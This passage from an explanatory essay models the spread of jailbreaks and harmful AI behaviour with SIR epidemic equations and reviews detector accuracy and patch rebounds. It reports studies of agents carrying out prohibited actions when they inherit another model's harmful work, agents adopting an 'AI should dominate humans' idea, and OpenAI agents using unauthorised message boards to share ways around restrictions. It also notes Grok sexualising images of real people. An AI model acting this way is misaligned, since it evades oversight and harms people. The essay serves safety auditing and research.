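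The later essay, *Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026), tries to turn the comparison into predictions. It treats the pattern of text as what reproduces and the persona as a symptom, so even a persona that seems kind could belong to a pattern that harms people. The pattern might spread through a long private relationship with a chatbot, through public posts, through the training data of later models, or directly between AI systems. Douglas expects each route to favour different variants. For example, a pattern that depends on a lasting relationship has to leave the user well enough to keep chatting, while one that spreads through training data only needs the user to upload a text once.

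According to the essay, increasingly distinct variants should exist by late 2026, each adapted to its own route. If the personas still looked much the same, or if single personas used many routes at once, that would count against the theory. Douglas also wrote that the comparison might fail because texts can be recombined freely, unlike the genes of most parasites, and because companies replace the models that host them every few months. A more basic difficulty for an auditor is that a single transmission rate (β) for Reddit posts and training data would not accurately describe either route. A seed posted on Reddit can produce a new case the same day, whereas one that spreads through training data cannot do so until there is a new model.

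### A model of infected agent sessions

Text can pass between AI agents without anybody deciding to share it, because one agent's output may become another's input. In *Agent Smith*, an early simulation from 2024, a jailbreak spread through a population of agents that met in random pairs. Random pairing is very close to the mixing that the SIR equations assume, so the simulation shows what can happen under favourable conditions but is little evidence of how agents meet in practice.

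Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab have a more detailed model that sorts working sessions into the four SEIR groups, so two sessions of the same AI model can be in different states. A session is exposed when it has received unsafe work from another session. It becomes infected if it continues that work by proposing or carrying out a prohibited action, and it can then pass the work on. It counts as recovered once it returns to safe behaviour or someone isolates or resets it.

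A reset session can become susceptible again because recovery gives no lasting immunity. Unlike in the plain SIR model, a session can also move from susceptible (S) to infected (I) spontaneously. Even if this is very rare, it can be likely to happen at least once over many decisions. If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it, the probability of at least one case in 10,000 decisions is 63%.

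When all sessions are alike, the basic reproduction number is R0 = dq, where d is the average number of times an infected session hands its work to another before it recovers, and q is the probability that the recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour. If infected sessions average four handoffs and each recipient has a 30% chance of adopting the behaviour, R0 is 1.2. This formula is equivalent to β/γ, because β is the rate of handoffs multiplied by q, and 1/γ is the average time before recovery. For agents, a provider can in principle measure d by logging every handoff and q by running an experiment.

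Wu and colleagues tested a version of q. They wrote 20 scenarios, mostly administrative and technical tasks, and ran four AI models through each one under three conditions: a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, or another model's unfinished harmful work with the instruction to continue. They counted a case only if the model carried out the prohibited action. This happened in 0–5% of runs with normal tasks and 40–95% of runs where the model was given the unfinished work.

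When asked directly, these four models caused harm in 10–90% of runs, but all four did so more often when they inherited the work. The rate for one DeepSeek model rose from 40% to 85%. A model's refusal of harmful requests therefore does not reliably show that it will resist harmful behaviour from another agent.

The threshold for growth depends heavily on how much of one agent's unfinished work reaches the next, which was fixed in the experiment but would vary in a real deployment. If these rates are used as q in the formula for R0, slightly more than one handoff per infected session would be enough for growth at 95%, and more than 2.5 would be needed at 40%. When the next agent received only part of the unfinished work, harm fell to between 0% and 20% in the two models tested. At a q of 5%, growth would need more than 20 handoffs per infected session.

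The low rates don't necessarily mean that the agents resisted, either. The DeepSeek model caused no harm when it received only part of the work, but all 60 of its runs timed out or ended without a resolution. An auditor who counted every session without a harmful action as recovered would have given it a perfect score. Each scenario was also run only once per condition, so the rates on normal tasks are imprecise. Even if no harm occurs in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13.9%.

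Wu and colleagues also examined 14 public set-ups for testing AI agents, looking for ways that supposedly separate sessions could exchange information. In one set-up, they passed data between two separate environments. They had supplied the address themselves, so this showed that a path existed but not that an agent would find it. The paper states that the work does not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade. They also did not measure d, the recovery rate or R0, which would require experiments on groups of connected agents.

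### More links, more cases

A small experiment of this kind shows how contacts affect the count. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 and gave one of them a false claim. They varied the number of other agents with which each agent could communicate:

| Links per agent | New adopters in the first round | Share of exposed agents that adopted the claim |
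|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% |

The figures are averages over 36 tasks. The agents were equally easy to persuade in all three networks, and the number of new cases rose only because more agents heard the claim. An auditor who saw just the middle column might conclude that the agents had become easier to persuade and retrain the model, even though removing some links would have been enough.

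Even with five links per agent, the claim spread on average to only a third of the other five agents, or about 1.7, in the 12 tasks where the researchers let the process run to its end. This was no more than the first-round average across all the tasks. A reproduction number above 1 implies growth only while there are new agents to expose, and here the first round had already exposed everyone.

In larger simulated networks, the claim also spread less reliably than the threshold of 1 might suggest. Among 32 agents with a reproduction number of 1.2, it reached at least seven agents in only 19.6% of runs. With a reproduction number of 0.64, it still did so in 4.6% of runs. The agents followed fixed probabilities instead of running a language model, so these figures illustrate how chance affects small populations and do not estimate how any AI product behaves.

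Niu and colleagues also showed that adding links raises the reproduction number if each link carries a fixed amount of communication, but not if each agent has a fixed total to divide among its links. The fixed total corresponds to the modern SIR equations, which seemed the safer choice for human users. An agent that can message everyone with almost no effort may fit Kermack and McKendrick's original version better.

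### The shape of the spread curves

An SIR epidemic begins with roughly exponential growth, because each new case adds another source of infection. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulation of personal AI assistants whose users exchanged documents, infections grew roughly linearly. In the largest populations, which had 30 assistants each, about one more assistant became infected every two time steps. By the end, the infection had reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running either of the two most susceptible models.

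The spread was limited mainly by how often clean assistants read infected documents. When a clean assistant read one, it became infected between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. An infected assistant could spread the infection only when its user asked it to write something and another user's assistant then read it, so more infected assistants did not quickly lead to more infections.

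The curves did follow the SIR model in one respect. Assistants infected early infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and this number fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. An auditor who fitted the equations to the daily counts could still be misled. Suppose that one assistant in a population of 30 is infected every two time steps and that none recover. The equations then give a transmission rate (β) of 0.12 when five assistants are infected, 0.07 when 15 are, and 0.12 again when 25 are. It would look as if some measure had nearly halved transmission and then stopped working, even though new cases occurred at a constant pace.

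Individual assistants also varied widely around the average. In these populations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. The three assistants that infected the most others were also the most widely read in their populations. A provider might therefore achieve more by checking a few widely shared documents than by making every assistant slightly more resistant.

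Documents also remained infectious for a long time. One infected new readers for 41 time steps and accounted directly or indirectly for 22 of the 30 infections in its population. Resetting the assistant that wrote it would not have stopped the document from infecting readers. In the SIR equations, individuals stop causing new cases once they recover, so a model would need a separate group for infected documents, much as some models of cholera include contaminated water.

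### Ideas that change as they spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one AI agent an idea and an urge to spread it, then counted how many other agents adopted it. In one experiment, the agent was part of a team of six assigned to write software. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5 did not adopt it. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all spread.

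These results make the susceptible group (S) easier to define for agents than for people. A provider can test each model with a particular idea and count only the models that accept it. The provider has to repeat the test whenever the instructions change, because one added sentence can move almost every agent out of S.

The first agent could usually contact all the others directly. When it could contact only one, which then had to persuade the rest, few agents adopted the idea. High adoption in a small team may therefore come from one persistent source rather than a chain of infections. To study longer chains, the researchers paired agents for short conversations and wiped their working context after each one, so an idea survived only if the agent had saved it in a file. Some ideas lasted ten steps.

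The ideas sometimes changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about the importance of American technology became one about the type of computer the agents were running on. In another, a call for AI rights became a promise that each agent would take the next one seriously, with no position on rights. Some messages spread just as well after losing their original content. An auditor who counted every agent that passed on a message would have seen a steady epidemic, while one who counted only agents with the original belief would have seen it die out. For a harmful message, counting only agents with the original belief comes closer to measuring the harm, though the SIR equations are closer to describing the count of all agents that passed the message on.

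### Agents outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives some idea of whether agents influence each other outside experiments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that commenting on a post had, on average, no measurable effect on what an agent later posted about. The agents were as likely to move away from the post's content as towards it. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on the network for a month, found, however, that hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in the replies, though the agents rarely escalated it.

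The two findings are compatible if agents react to the current discussion and carry little of it into the next. The infectious period would then end with the discussion, leaving an outbreak little time to grow. Neither finding rules out the spread of a message designed to be saved and passed on, but both suggest that high adoption rates in experiments with such messages are a poor guide to how behaviour spreads in ordinary conversation between agents.

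More worrying evidence comes from incidents in which OpenAI's agents used message boards without permission. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood into an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation reported that an unauthorised board had about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion. A separate analysis found about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of these agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions.

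These agents clearly communicated, but it's less clear how so many of them ended up on the same board. One may have led another there, or they may have found it independently because their tasks had similar inputs. Wu and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations. They propose that future experiments record which session read which text and what it did next, so that researchers can trace a new case to a particular contact instead of inferring contact from the total number of cases.

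## How is a changing contact rate estimated from reported cases?

Few chatbot providers have records of who read which text, so an auditor will usually have to work back to the contact rate β(t) from daily totals. In the SIR equations, the number of new cases in a day is β(t) × S × I / N. Solving for β(t) gives:

β(t) = (new cases × N) / (S × I)

In the earlier example, the service had 5,700 new cases in a day, so the estimated contact rate is (5,700 × 1,000,000) / (20,000 × 950,000) = 0.3, the same rate that produced those cases.

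In *Sparse HP Filter*, Lee, Liao and colleagues (2020) applied this formula to COVID-19 in five countries. They calculated S by subtracting all confirmed cases from the population, and I by subtracting recoveries and deaths from the confirmed cases. An AI provider rarely has a count of recoveries, so it would have to assume a recovery rate γ and reduce I by that share each day. If the auditor assumes slower recovery, 40,000 of the 50,000 users ever infected might be counted as still infected, instead of 20,000. The same 5,700 cases would then give a β of 0.15.

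Case counts do little to correct a wrong assumption about γ. *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) fitted an SIR model to the first two weeks of March 2020 in Germany. It estimated the growth rate, β − γ, at about 28% per day, but many pairs of β and γ with that difference fitted equally well. Its estimate of 0.12 for γ came almost entirely from a prior assumption. An auditor who has only an early case curve has the same problem, and should publish the assumed γ next to every estimate of β.

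### Why one day's value is unreliable

Lee and colleagues considered the raw daily values too noisy to use. The SIR model is only a rough approximation, and their daily values were skewed and fluctuated much more at some times than at others.

Some of the noise comes from chance, which matters most in small outbreaks. If only 20 users are infected and 95% of the population is susceptible, a β of 0.3 produces an average of 5.7 new cases a day. Chance could easily produce three cases one day and nine the next, and the formula would then estimate β at 0.16 and 0.47, even though it was 0.3 on both days.

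Reporting habits also distort the estimate. German case counts fell every weekend and caught up during the week. If a provider's reviewers left half of Saturday's cases until Monday, the estimate for Saturday would be half the true value, and Monday's would be too high. Averaging over a week removes this pattern, but it also spreads the effect of a patch over a week, which hides the day β changed. Statisticians therefore usually limit how β can change, then look for the path within those limits that best fits the counts.

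### Constant pieces with change points

Dehning and colleagues assumed that β stays constant except at a few change points, where it moves to a new level over several days. Their model also included the weekly reporting pattern and a delay between infection and report. They fitted it as follows:

1. They wrote down a prior for each unknown, which is a range of plausible values before seeing the data. The priors placed the three change points near the dates of Germany's three main sets of measures.
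2. A computer proposed a value for every unknown and ran the SIR equations to produce a curve of daily cases.
3. It compared this curve with the reported cases and kept or rejected the proposal, depending on the fit and on the priors.
4. After thousands of repetitions, the proposals it had kept showed which values were plausible. The range containing the middle 95% of them is the 95% credible interval.

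The table gives their results for data up to April 21, 2020, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Change in β began around | New β | Daily growth in infections | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (initial level) | 0.43 (0.35–0.51) | 30% | none |
| March 6 (March 2–9) | 0.25 (0.20–0.30) | 12% | large events cancelled around March 9 |
| March 15 (March 13–17) | 0.15 (0.12–0.20) | 2% | schools and many shops closed on March 16 |
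| March 23 (March 20–25) | 0.09 (0.06–0.13) | −3% | contact ban from March 23 |

The dates fit the measures well, but the priors already favoured those dates. This is less of a concern because the researchers got consistent results with wider priors. The number of changes is less certain. Versions of the model with no change point or only one were clearly worse at predicting data points left out of the fit. Three change points did slightly better than two, but by less than one standard error, because the model with two could stretch its second change to cover part of the third. The case counts therefore do not firmly show that the contact ban had an effect of its own. *Change points in the spread of COVID-19* (2020), which also searched for change points in the German epidemic, questioned the effectiveness of the country's measures.

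Changes in β took about two weeks to show up in the German case counts, mostly because of the time between infection and report. A provider that searches its own logs for a known jailbreak could learn of a change much sooner. The delay could be far longer for manipulation than for COVID-19, because users may report harm months later.

Huang, Morsomme and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Changes in the Transmission Rate of a Stochastic Epidemic Model*, object to fixing change points at policy dates, because this ignores delays and rules out unplanned changes. Their method gives each reporting interval a hidden indicator, which is 1 if β changes in that interval and 0 if it doesn't. The prior makes changes unlikely, and the user can make changes in consecutive intervals even less likely. For example, with weekly data, a 5% prior chance of change each week implies two or three changes a year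 on average, and it would take strong evidence to infer many more.

Their model also treats each infection and recovery as a random event. Case counts do not contain the dates of these events, so the computer repeatedly fills in possible dates and updates the indicators and the values of β to match. This gives a probability of change for each interval and a range for each level of β. Huang and colleagues argue that models like the one for Germany, which add measurement error to a fixed curve, leave out the randomness of the spread itself. The uncertainty intervals from those models can therefore be too narrow, especially when there are few cases.

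Filling in the missing dates takes a lot of computing. Whitaker, Golightly and colleagues (2024) write in *Sequential Bayesian inference for stochastic epidemic models of cumulative incidence* that this typically limits such methods to a few thousand cases. That may be enough for a jailbreak in a small forum, but the example service had 50,000 cases before the day began.

### A random walk in log β

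If an auditor has no idea when β might have changed, it can be allowed to drift a little every day. Dureau, Ballesteros and Bogich (2018), in the documentation for the software library *S|S|M*, describe this approach for the 2009 swine flu epidemic in London. The epidemic had two waves, which suggested to them that the conditions driving it had changed along the way. They modelled the logarithm of β as a random walk. In daily steps, this means:

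log β(tomorrow) = log β(today) + σ × (a random number with mean 0 and variance 1)

The logarithm keeps β above zero, and σ controls how quickly β can change. If σ is 0.05 and β is 0.3 today, β will typically be between about 0.285 and 0.315 tomorrow, and between about 0.25 and 0.37 in sixteen days. A larger σ lets the estimate follow the data more closely, including the noise.

Whitaker and colleagues fitted a model of this kind with a particle filter. The filter runs thousands of simulated epidemics, called particles, each with its own S, I and β. When a new case count arrives, the filter gives more weight to the particles that predicted it well, then copies those and drops most of the others. The β values of the surviving particles show the plausible range of β. Because the filter updates with every new count, it would suit a provider monitoring an outbreak as it happens.

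This approach can work well when the model is right. *Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models* simulated an epidemic in which β rose and fell in regular waves, then recovered those waves from the simulated case counts. But the data came from the same kind of model that the paper fitted, with an observation rate of 1. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the approach works in an outbreak where many cases go unseen, or where people are not infecting each other at all.

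A random walk also handles sudden changes poorly. If a patch halves β overnight, a model with a small σ will show a decline over several days. The auditor might conclude that users were gradually losing interest in the jailbreak before and after the patch.

### Straight lines with kinks

Lee and colleagues thought it unlikely that social distancing and lockdowns would make the contact rate jump within a few days. They therefore assumed that log β follows a few straight lines and looked for the kinks, which are the dates on which the slope changes. If y is the log of the raw daily estimate and f is the trend, their filter finds the trend that minimises

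Σ (y(t) − f(t))² + λ × Σ (f(t−1) − 2f(t) + f(t+1))²

with no more than κ kinks. The first sum measures how far the trend is from the data, and the second how sharply it bends. To choose λ and κ, the researchers left out one day at a time and checked how well the trend from the other days predicted it. They considered only 2, 3 and 4 as the maximum number of kinks, because more would be hard to interpret.

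If the slope of log β is −0.05 a day, the contact rate falls by about 5% a day and halves in about two weeks. The filter returns one best-fit line and one set of dates, without the uncertainty ranges that the Bayesian methods give, so an auditor can't tell from the output whether a kink on March 20 could equally well have been on March 14.

The researchers found that the kinks matched actual events in each country. That is encouraging, but so much happened in the spring of 2020 that most dates would have been close to some event. They also compared their filter with an older one that fitted the data equally well but produced more kinks. With the older filter, an auditor who treated each kink as the effect of some measure would have had more effects to explain from the same data.

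For an AI provider, change points seem to suit a patch that takes effect within hours, while kinks would suit a jailbreak that users gradually stop using. If the auditor doesn't know which to expect, it would be worth fitting both and reporting only the changes that appear in each.

### A perfect fit proves very little

In *Recovering the time-dependent transmission rate from infection data*, Pollicott, Wang and Weiss (2009) proved that an SIR model can reproduce almost any infection curve exactly if β is free to change over time.

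Suppose we draw a smooth curve for the number of infected people, I, and choose a recovery rate γ. The slope of the curve gives the daily change in I. Adding the recoveries, γ × I, gives the number of new infections needed each day, and subtracting these from the susceptible group gives S. β is then the only unknown left in its formula, so we can solve for it.

The main condition is that the curve never falls faster than the recovery rate. If γ is 0.1, the infected group shrinks by about 10% a day when nobody new is infected, and it could shrink faster only if β were negative. The starting value of β must also be small enough that the model does not run out of susceptible people. Most real data meet the main condition, but so would many curves unrelated to contagion, such as one produced by a company's release schedule.

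An auditor therefore can't use the fit of an SIR model with a changing β as evidence that a harmful behaviour spreads between users, because the model would have fitted the case counts almost as easily if the behaviour had not spread at all. The three methods above make the model less flexible by restricting β, but how much less depends on the auditor's choice of σ, κ or the number of change points.

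Even if the behaviour does spread between users, a perfect fit doesn't determine β. Pollicott and colleagues showed that infinitely many versions of β(t) reproduce the same curve, one for each permitted starting value. In the earlier jailbreak example, S/N was 0.99 if the auditor counted every customer and 0.5 if they counted only interested users. The second choice gives a β almost twice as high, but both choices match the case counts exactly.

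The cycles in the estimated contact rate, β, are more dependable than its size. Pollicott and colleagues applied their method to measles in the UK between 1948 and 1956. Over a wide range of starting values, β had a yearly cycle and a cycle that repeated three times a year, in line with the breaks between school terms. Both cycles remained when the researchers corrected for the roughly half of cases that doctors had not reported.

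Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Inverse Reconstruction of Time-Varying Transmission Rates*, found something similar for influenza in the United States. They estimated β from the same weekly data with eight models, which differed in whether they included immunity, vaccination and a latent period between infection and infectiousness. The peaks and troughs of β came at nearly the same times in all eight, but their heights varied. Models with vaccination or a latent period gave higher values because each infectious person had to infect more of the people still at risk to produce the same number of cases.

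An auditor can therefore be more confident that β fell in the second week of May than that it fell to 0.15. But all eight models assumed that influenza passes from person to person, so their agreement is not evidence that an AI behaviour spreads that way. The measles result is more convincing because the school calendar was independent of the case data. For a jailbreak, forum records might provide comparable support if β rose whenever a post containing the prompt became popular. The auditor could also hold back some cases and check whether the model predicts them, which is a harder test than fitting known cases.

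### Which measure gets the credit

A provider will often want to know which of several fixes worked. Seth Flaxman and others at Imperial College London tried to answer this question for COVID-19 in a 2020 *Nature* paper, which estimated the effects of five measures in 11 European countries: encouraging social distancing, self-isolation, closing schools, banning public events, and lockdown. According to *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies*, they estimated the reproduction number from deaths, which researchers considered more reliable than reported cases, and found that the measures together had brought it below 1.

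The paper attributed most of the fall in transmission to lockdown. *The coronavirus response* quotes the paper's estimates that lockdown reduced transmission by 81% (interval 75% to 87%) and that the measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths. Newspapers reported these findings widely, and the Belgian state reportedly cited the paper in court to defend its policy.

In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020), Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues ran simulations with the code from the paper they were critiquing and concluded that the paper did not justify its claims about individual measures. The results were so sensitive to the model's assumptions that the available data could not reliably separate the effect of one measure from that of another. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the data cannot single out one set of parameter values among those that fit.

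Suppose a government closes schools and orders a lockdown three days later, and β falls from 0.4 to 0.1 over the same period. Each measure may have halved β. Or the school closures may have reduced it by 5%, to 0.38, and the lockdown by a further 74%. The two accounts differ only in the infections that occurred during those three days. Deaths from these infections come weeks later and spread over many days, so they are hard to separate from deaths caused by earlier and later infections. If the data can hardly distinguish the two accounts, the answer depends on the prior. A prior that makes a few large effects more likely will tend to attribute the fall to one measure, while one that makes many moderate effects more likely will tend to divide it between them.

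Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal with *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. They had already accepted part of the criticism in their original paper, where they wrote that the measures had followed each other too closely for any individual effect except lockdown's to be identifiable. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether lockdown's effect could be identified separately. The total effect of all the measures is easier to estimate than each one's share, because the model does not have to separate events that were days apart.

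AI providers can easily create the same problem, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's system prompt only a day before it began to withdraw the sycophantic update. But providers have an advantage over governments because they can give a fix to a random half of users first and compare the two halves.

### When the detector changes

All these methods start from reported cases, and a provider finds only some of the true cases. Epidemiologists call the share it finds ascertainment. If this share is constant, it has little effect on β. For example, if the provider in the first example finds half of all cases, it will count 2,850 new cases and 10,000 infected users, and estimate that 975,000 users are susceptible. The formula then gives 0.29 instead of 0.3, because new cases and infected users are both halved and their ratio stays the same. The small remaining error comes from overestimating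 the number of susceptible users.

The undercounts of new and existing cases no longer cancel when the share of cases detected changes. Suppose the detector had been finding 80% of cases, so the provider knows of 16,000 infected and 24,000 recovered users. If it also finds 80% of today's 5,700 new cases, β is estimated at 0.30. If users have started to reword the jailbreak and the detector finds only 40%, the provider counts 2,280 new cases and estimates β at 0.15, half the true value, even though transmission hasn't changed.

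The error then shrinks as users detected at the old rate recover and the count of infected users comes to reflect the new rate. With the true β still at 0.3 and γ at 0.1, the estimate would climb back to about 0.25 within a week, and an auditor might well conclude that a fix had worked at first and then worn off. An improved detector has the opposite effect. If ascertainment rises from 40% to 80%, the estimate jumps to 0.58, so a provider that invests in better detection could appear to have caused an outbreak.

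Reporting delays have a similar effect on estimates for the most recent days. If only 70% of today's cases have reached the provider, today's β will appear to be 0.21. Wang and Wang treat reported cases as the true number, and they list missing cases and late reports as limitations of their estimates.

Whitaker and colleagues add a reporting rate to their model to account for under-reporting, and in one application they also let this rate drift over time. But halving the reporting rate gives the same number of reported cases on the day of the change as halving β. The following days differ somewhat, as the climb back to 0.25 shows, though a real change in β a few days later could produce much the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need evidence beyond the case counts, such as a sample of conversations that people have checked by hand.

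### How quickly jailbreak detectors become outdated

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how the accuracy of a jailbreak detector changes over time. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and tested it on the following months without updating it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

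Retraining the detector every week on the previous week's requests, using its own classifications as labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole test period from about 4% to 0.3%. It wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. It did as well as a detector retrained on human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector still recognised most of the new ones and could learn from them.

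A decline of this size would hardly affect an estimate of β. Even if the miss rate had risen from 0.2% to 5.5% overnight, a β of 0.3 would have appeared as 0.28. A completely new type of jailbreak could distort the estimate more. Piet and colleagues tested the weekly retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from its training data. Among the attacks that produced a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. If such attacks suddenly made up half of all new cases, ascertainment would fall from nearly 100% to about 56%, and a β of 0.3 would appear as 0.17.

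The data are also from 2023, and they do not show how often people used each jailbreak. About 3,000 of the 3,900 examples came from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on prompts. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts at random. Each draw had an equal chance of favouring prompts with many votes, to represent novices, or prompts whose votes were rising fastest, to represent experienced users. The researchers themselves added the harmful requests to most of the prompts, and they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Real attackers often do, so detectors in use may become outdated faster. Because the researchers also assumed that people choose popular prompts, the daily mix is not evidence that jailbreaks spread by imitation.

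False alarms also distort β, especially when an outbreak is small. If users send 1,000,000 harmless requests a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them adds 1,000 false cases a day. That is tolerable when there are 5,700 real cases, but with only 50, the estimate would mostly reflect the detector's mistakes.

Piet and colleagues also built a second detector, which tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. When a model gives a harmful answer, this detector replaces the harmful request in the prompt with each of ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, and its accuracy did not decline over the ten months. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, which is too many for counting cases directly, but a provider could run it alongside the main detector and have people check the prompts it flags.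 If β appears to fall just as the second detector begins to find many jailbreaks that the first one misses, those missed cases probably explain the fall.

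## What do thresholds and rebounds look like when a provider changes the system?

A provider can estimate β to measure how far a fix has reduced transmission. The number of users who are still susceptible also affects whether the outbreak then ends and how fast it comes back if the fix fails, but a chart of current cases doesn't show that number.

### The threshold

The threshold comes from the equation for the infected group:

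dI/dt = β(t) × S × I / N − γ × I

Both terms contain γ or I in a way that lets us rearrange them:

dI/dt = γ × I × (β(t) × S / (γ × N) − 1)

Since γ and I are positive during an outbreak, the sign depends only on the bracket. The infected group grows when β(t)S/(γN), which is R(t), exceeds 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, whatever the group's size. If R(t) is 2, the group grows whether it has 20 users or 20,000, so a low case count does not by itself show that the outbreak is shrinking.

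With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, R0 is 3. Spread stops once fewer than a third of users are susceptible, which means that two thirds are immune (in general, 1 − 1/R0). A provider could instead push β below 0.1, or find and stop misuse quickly enough to raise γ above 0.3. The threshold follows from these equations, and some models of rumour spread have no threshold.

### Why an unchecked outbreak goes past the threshold

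If users become immune only by being infected first, the outbreak continues after two thirds of them have been infected. In a service with 1,000,000 users, the number infected at once peaks at about 301,000, when the susceptible group falls to a third of users. Each infected user then infects fewer than one other person on average, but together they and the people they infect cause another 274,000 cases before the outbreak dies out. By then it has reached about 94% of users.

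To get this figure, divide the equation for dS/dt by the one for dR/dt. The infected group and the time both cancel, leaving dS/dR = −R0 × S/N. As R rises, S therefore falls exponentially. At the end nobody is infected, so every user is either susceptible or recovered. If the outbreak starts with very few cases, the share of users it eventually infects, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

There is no simple formula for z, but a guess is easy to check. With R0 = 3 and z = 0.94, the exponential term is e^(−2.82), or about 0.06, and 1 − 0.06 gives 0.94 again.

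| R0 | Immune share that stops growth | Share eventually infected if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

These forecasts depend on γ, which is uncertain. The two auditors in the earlier example, who estimated R0 as 1.5 and 3 from the same case curve, would forecast that the behaviour reaches 58% and 94% of users respectively. The forecasts also depend on who counts as susceptible. If only 20,000 customers would ever want a jailbreak, 94% means 18,800 people instead of 940,000.

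### A patch that works for 30 days

Suppose a jailbreak has 1,000 users in a service of 1,000,000, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. On day 15 the provider ships a patch that lowers β to 0.05. On day 45 somebody finds a way around it, and β returns to 0.3. Solving the equations numerically, in very small time steps, gives these figures:

| Day | β | Susceptible | Infected | R(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
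| 15, just after the patch | 0.05 | 971,300 | 19,300 | 0.49 |
| 45, just before it fails | 0.05 | 957,200 | 4,100 | 0.48 |
| 45, just after it fails | 0.3 | 957,200 | 4,100 | 2.9 |
| 53 | 0.3 | about 934,000 | about 19,000 | 2.8 |

A rough hand calculation gives numbers close to the simulation's. While nearly everyone is susceptible, the infected group grows at a rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day, which would turn 1,000 cases into about 20,000 in 15 days. Under the patch it shrinks at 0.05 per day, which would leave about 4,500 after another 30 days. The simulated numbers are a little lower because some of the people infected users reach have already had the jailbreak. Using one-day time steps, as in the first section's example, makes a bigger difference. It gives only about 15,000 cases on day 15, because people infected during one day can't infect anyone else until the next.

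The patch reduced the infected group by 79% over 30 days. On day 45, the provider could truthfully have announced that drop, but 96% of users were still susceptible. When the patch failed, R(t) therefore went straight back to 2.9, and the infected group returned to its pre-patch size in a little over eight days.

If the provider does nothing more, the outbreak eventually infects 93.5% of users, compared with 94.1% without any patch. The month of low numbers therefore spared only about 5,600 people out of a million and lowered the peak from 301,000 to 276,000. The provider mainly gained about 38 days, which are valuable if engineers use them to build a lasting fix.

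Reducing cases further delays the rebound, but the delay grows slowly. If only ten infected users had remained on day 45, the count would have taken about 41 days to return to 19,300, so a 400-fold reduction in remaining cases would have delayed the rebound by about a month. Chance also matters when so few cases remain. A single remaining user would have roughly a one in three chance of stopping before the jailbreak spread widely again, but with ten users a rebound would be almost certain.

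Partial failures are harder to detect. If users find a workaround that raises β only to 0.12, R(t) is 1.15 and the number of infected users doubles in about 47 days. For the first few weeks, ordinary fluctuations in the daily counts could easily hide that growth. A provider that tested the old jailbreak and its known variants against the patched model every day would probably notice sooner than one that waited for cases to rise.

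### Rebounds with no change in β

If recovered users become susceptible again, as in the SIRS model, the outbreak may settle at a persistent level instead of dying out. At that level the infected group is constant, so R(t) is exactly 1 and S/N equals 1/R0. The flow into the recovered group must also equal the flow out, so γ × I = ω × R, where ω is the share of recovered users who lose their immunity each day. Together these conditions give

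I = N × (1 − 1/R0) × ω / (γ + ω)

With R0 = 3, γ = 0.1 and ω = 0.01, about 60,600 users are infected at any time. Every day about 6,060 users become infected, the same number recover and the same number lose their immunity. The case count therefore stays constant, and a provider could call the situation stable even though thousands of people take up the jailbreak every day.

Halving the transmission rate β would reduce the persistent level to about 30,300. Halving ω, so that recovered users stay immune for twice as long, would reduce it to about 31,700. In this example, preventing relapse helps nearly as much as preventing transmission, but a provider that tracks only new users of a jailbreak would not measure relapse.

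The number of infected users rises and falls before settling at the persistent level. Starting from 1,000 cases, it peaks at slightly more than 300,000, falls to roughly 32,000 about ten weeks later, and climbs back to about 74,000 after another ten or eleven weeks. β stays at 0.3 throughout, and the count more than doubles only because enough users have become susceptible again. Without knowing this, the provider's staff might spend weeks looking for a broken safeguard.

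### Fourteen times as many images in nine days

The misuse of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X shows how hard it is to apply these ideas to real counts. Users could reply to a photo and ask Grok's public account to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress or sexualise real people, including children.

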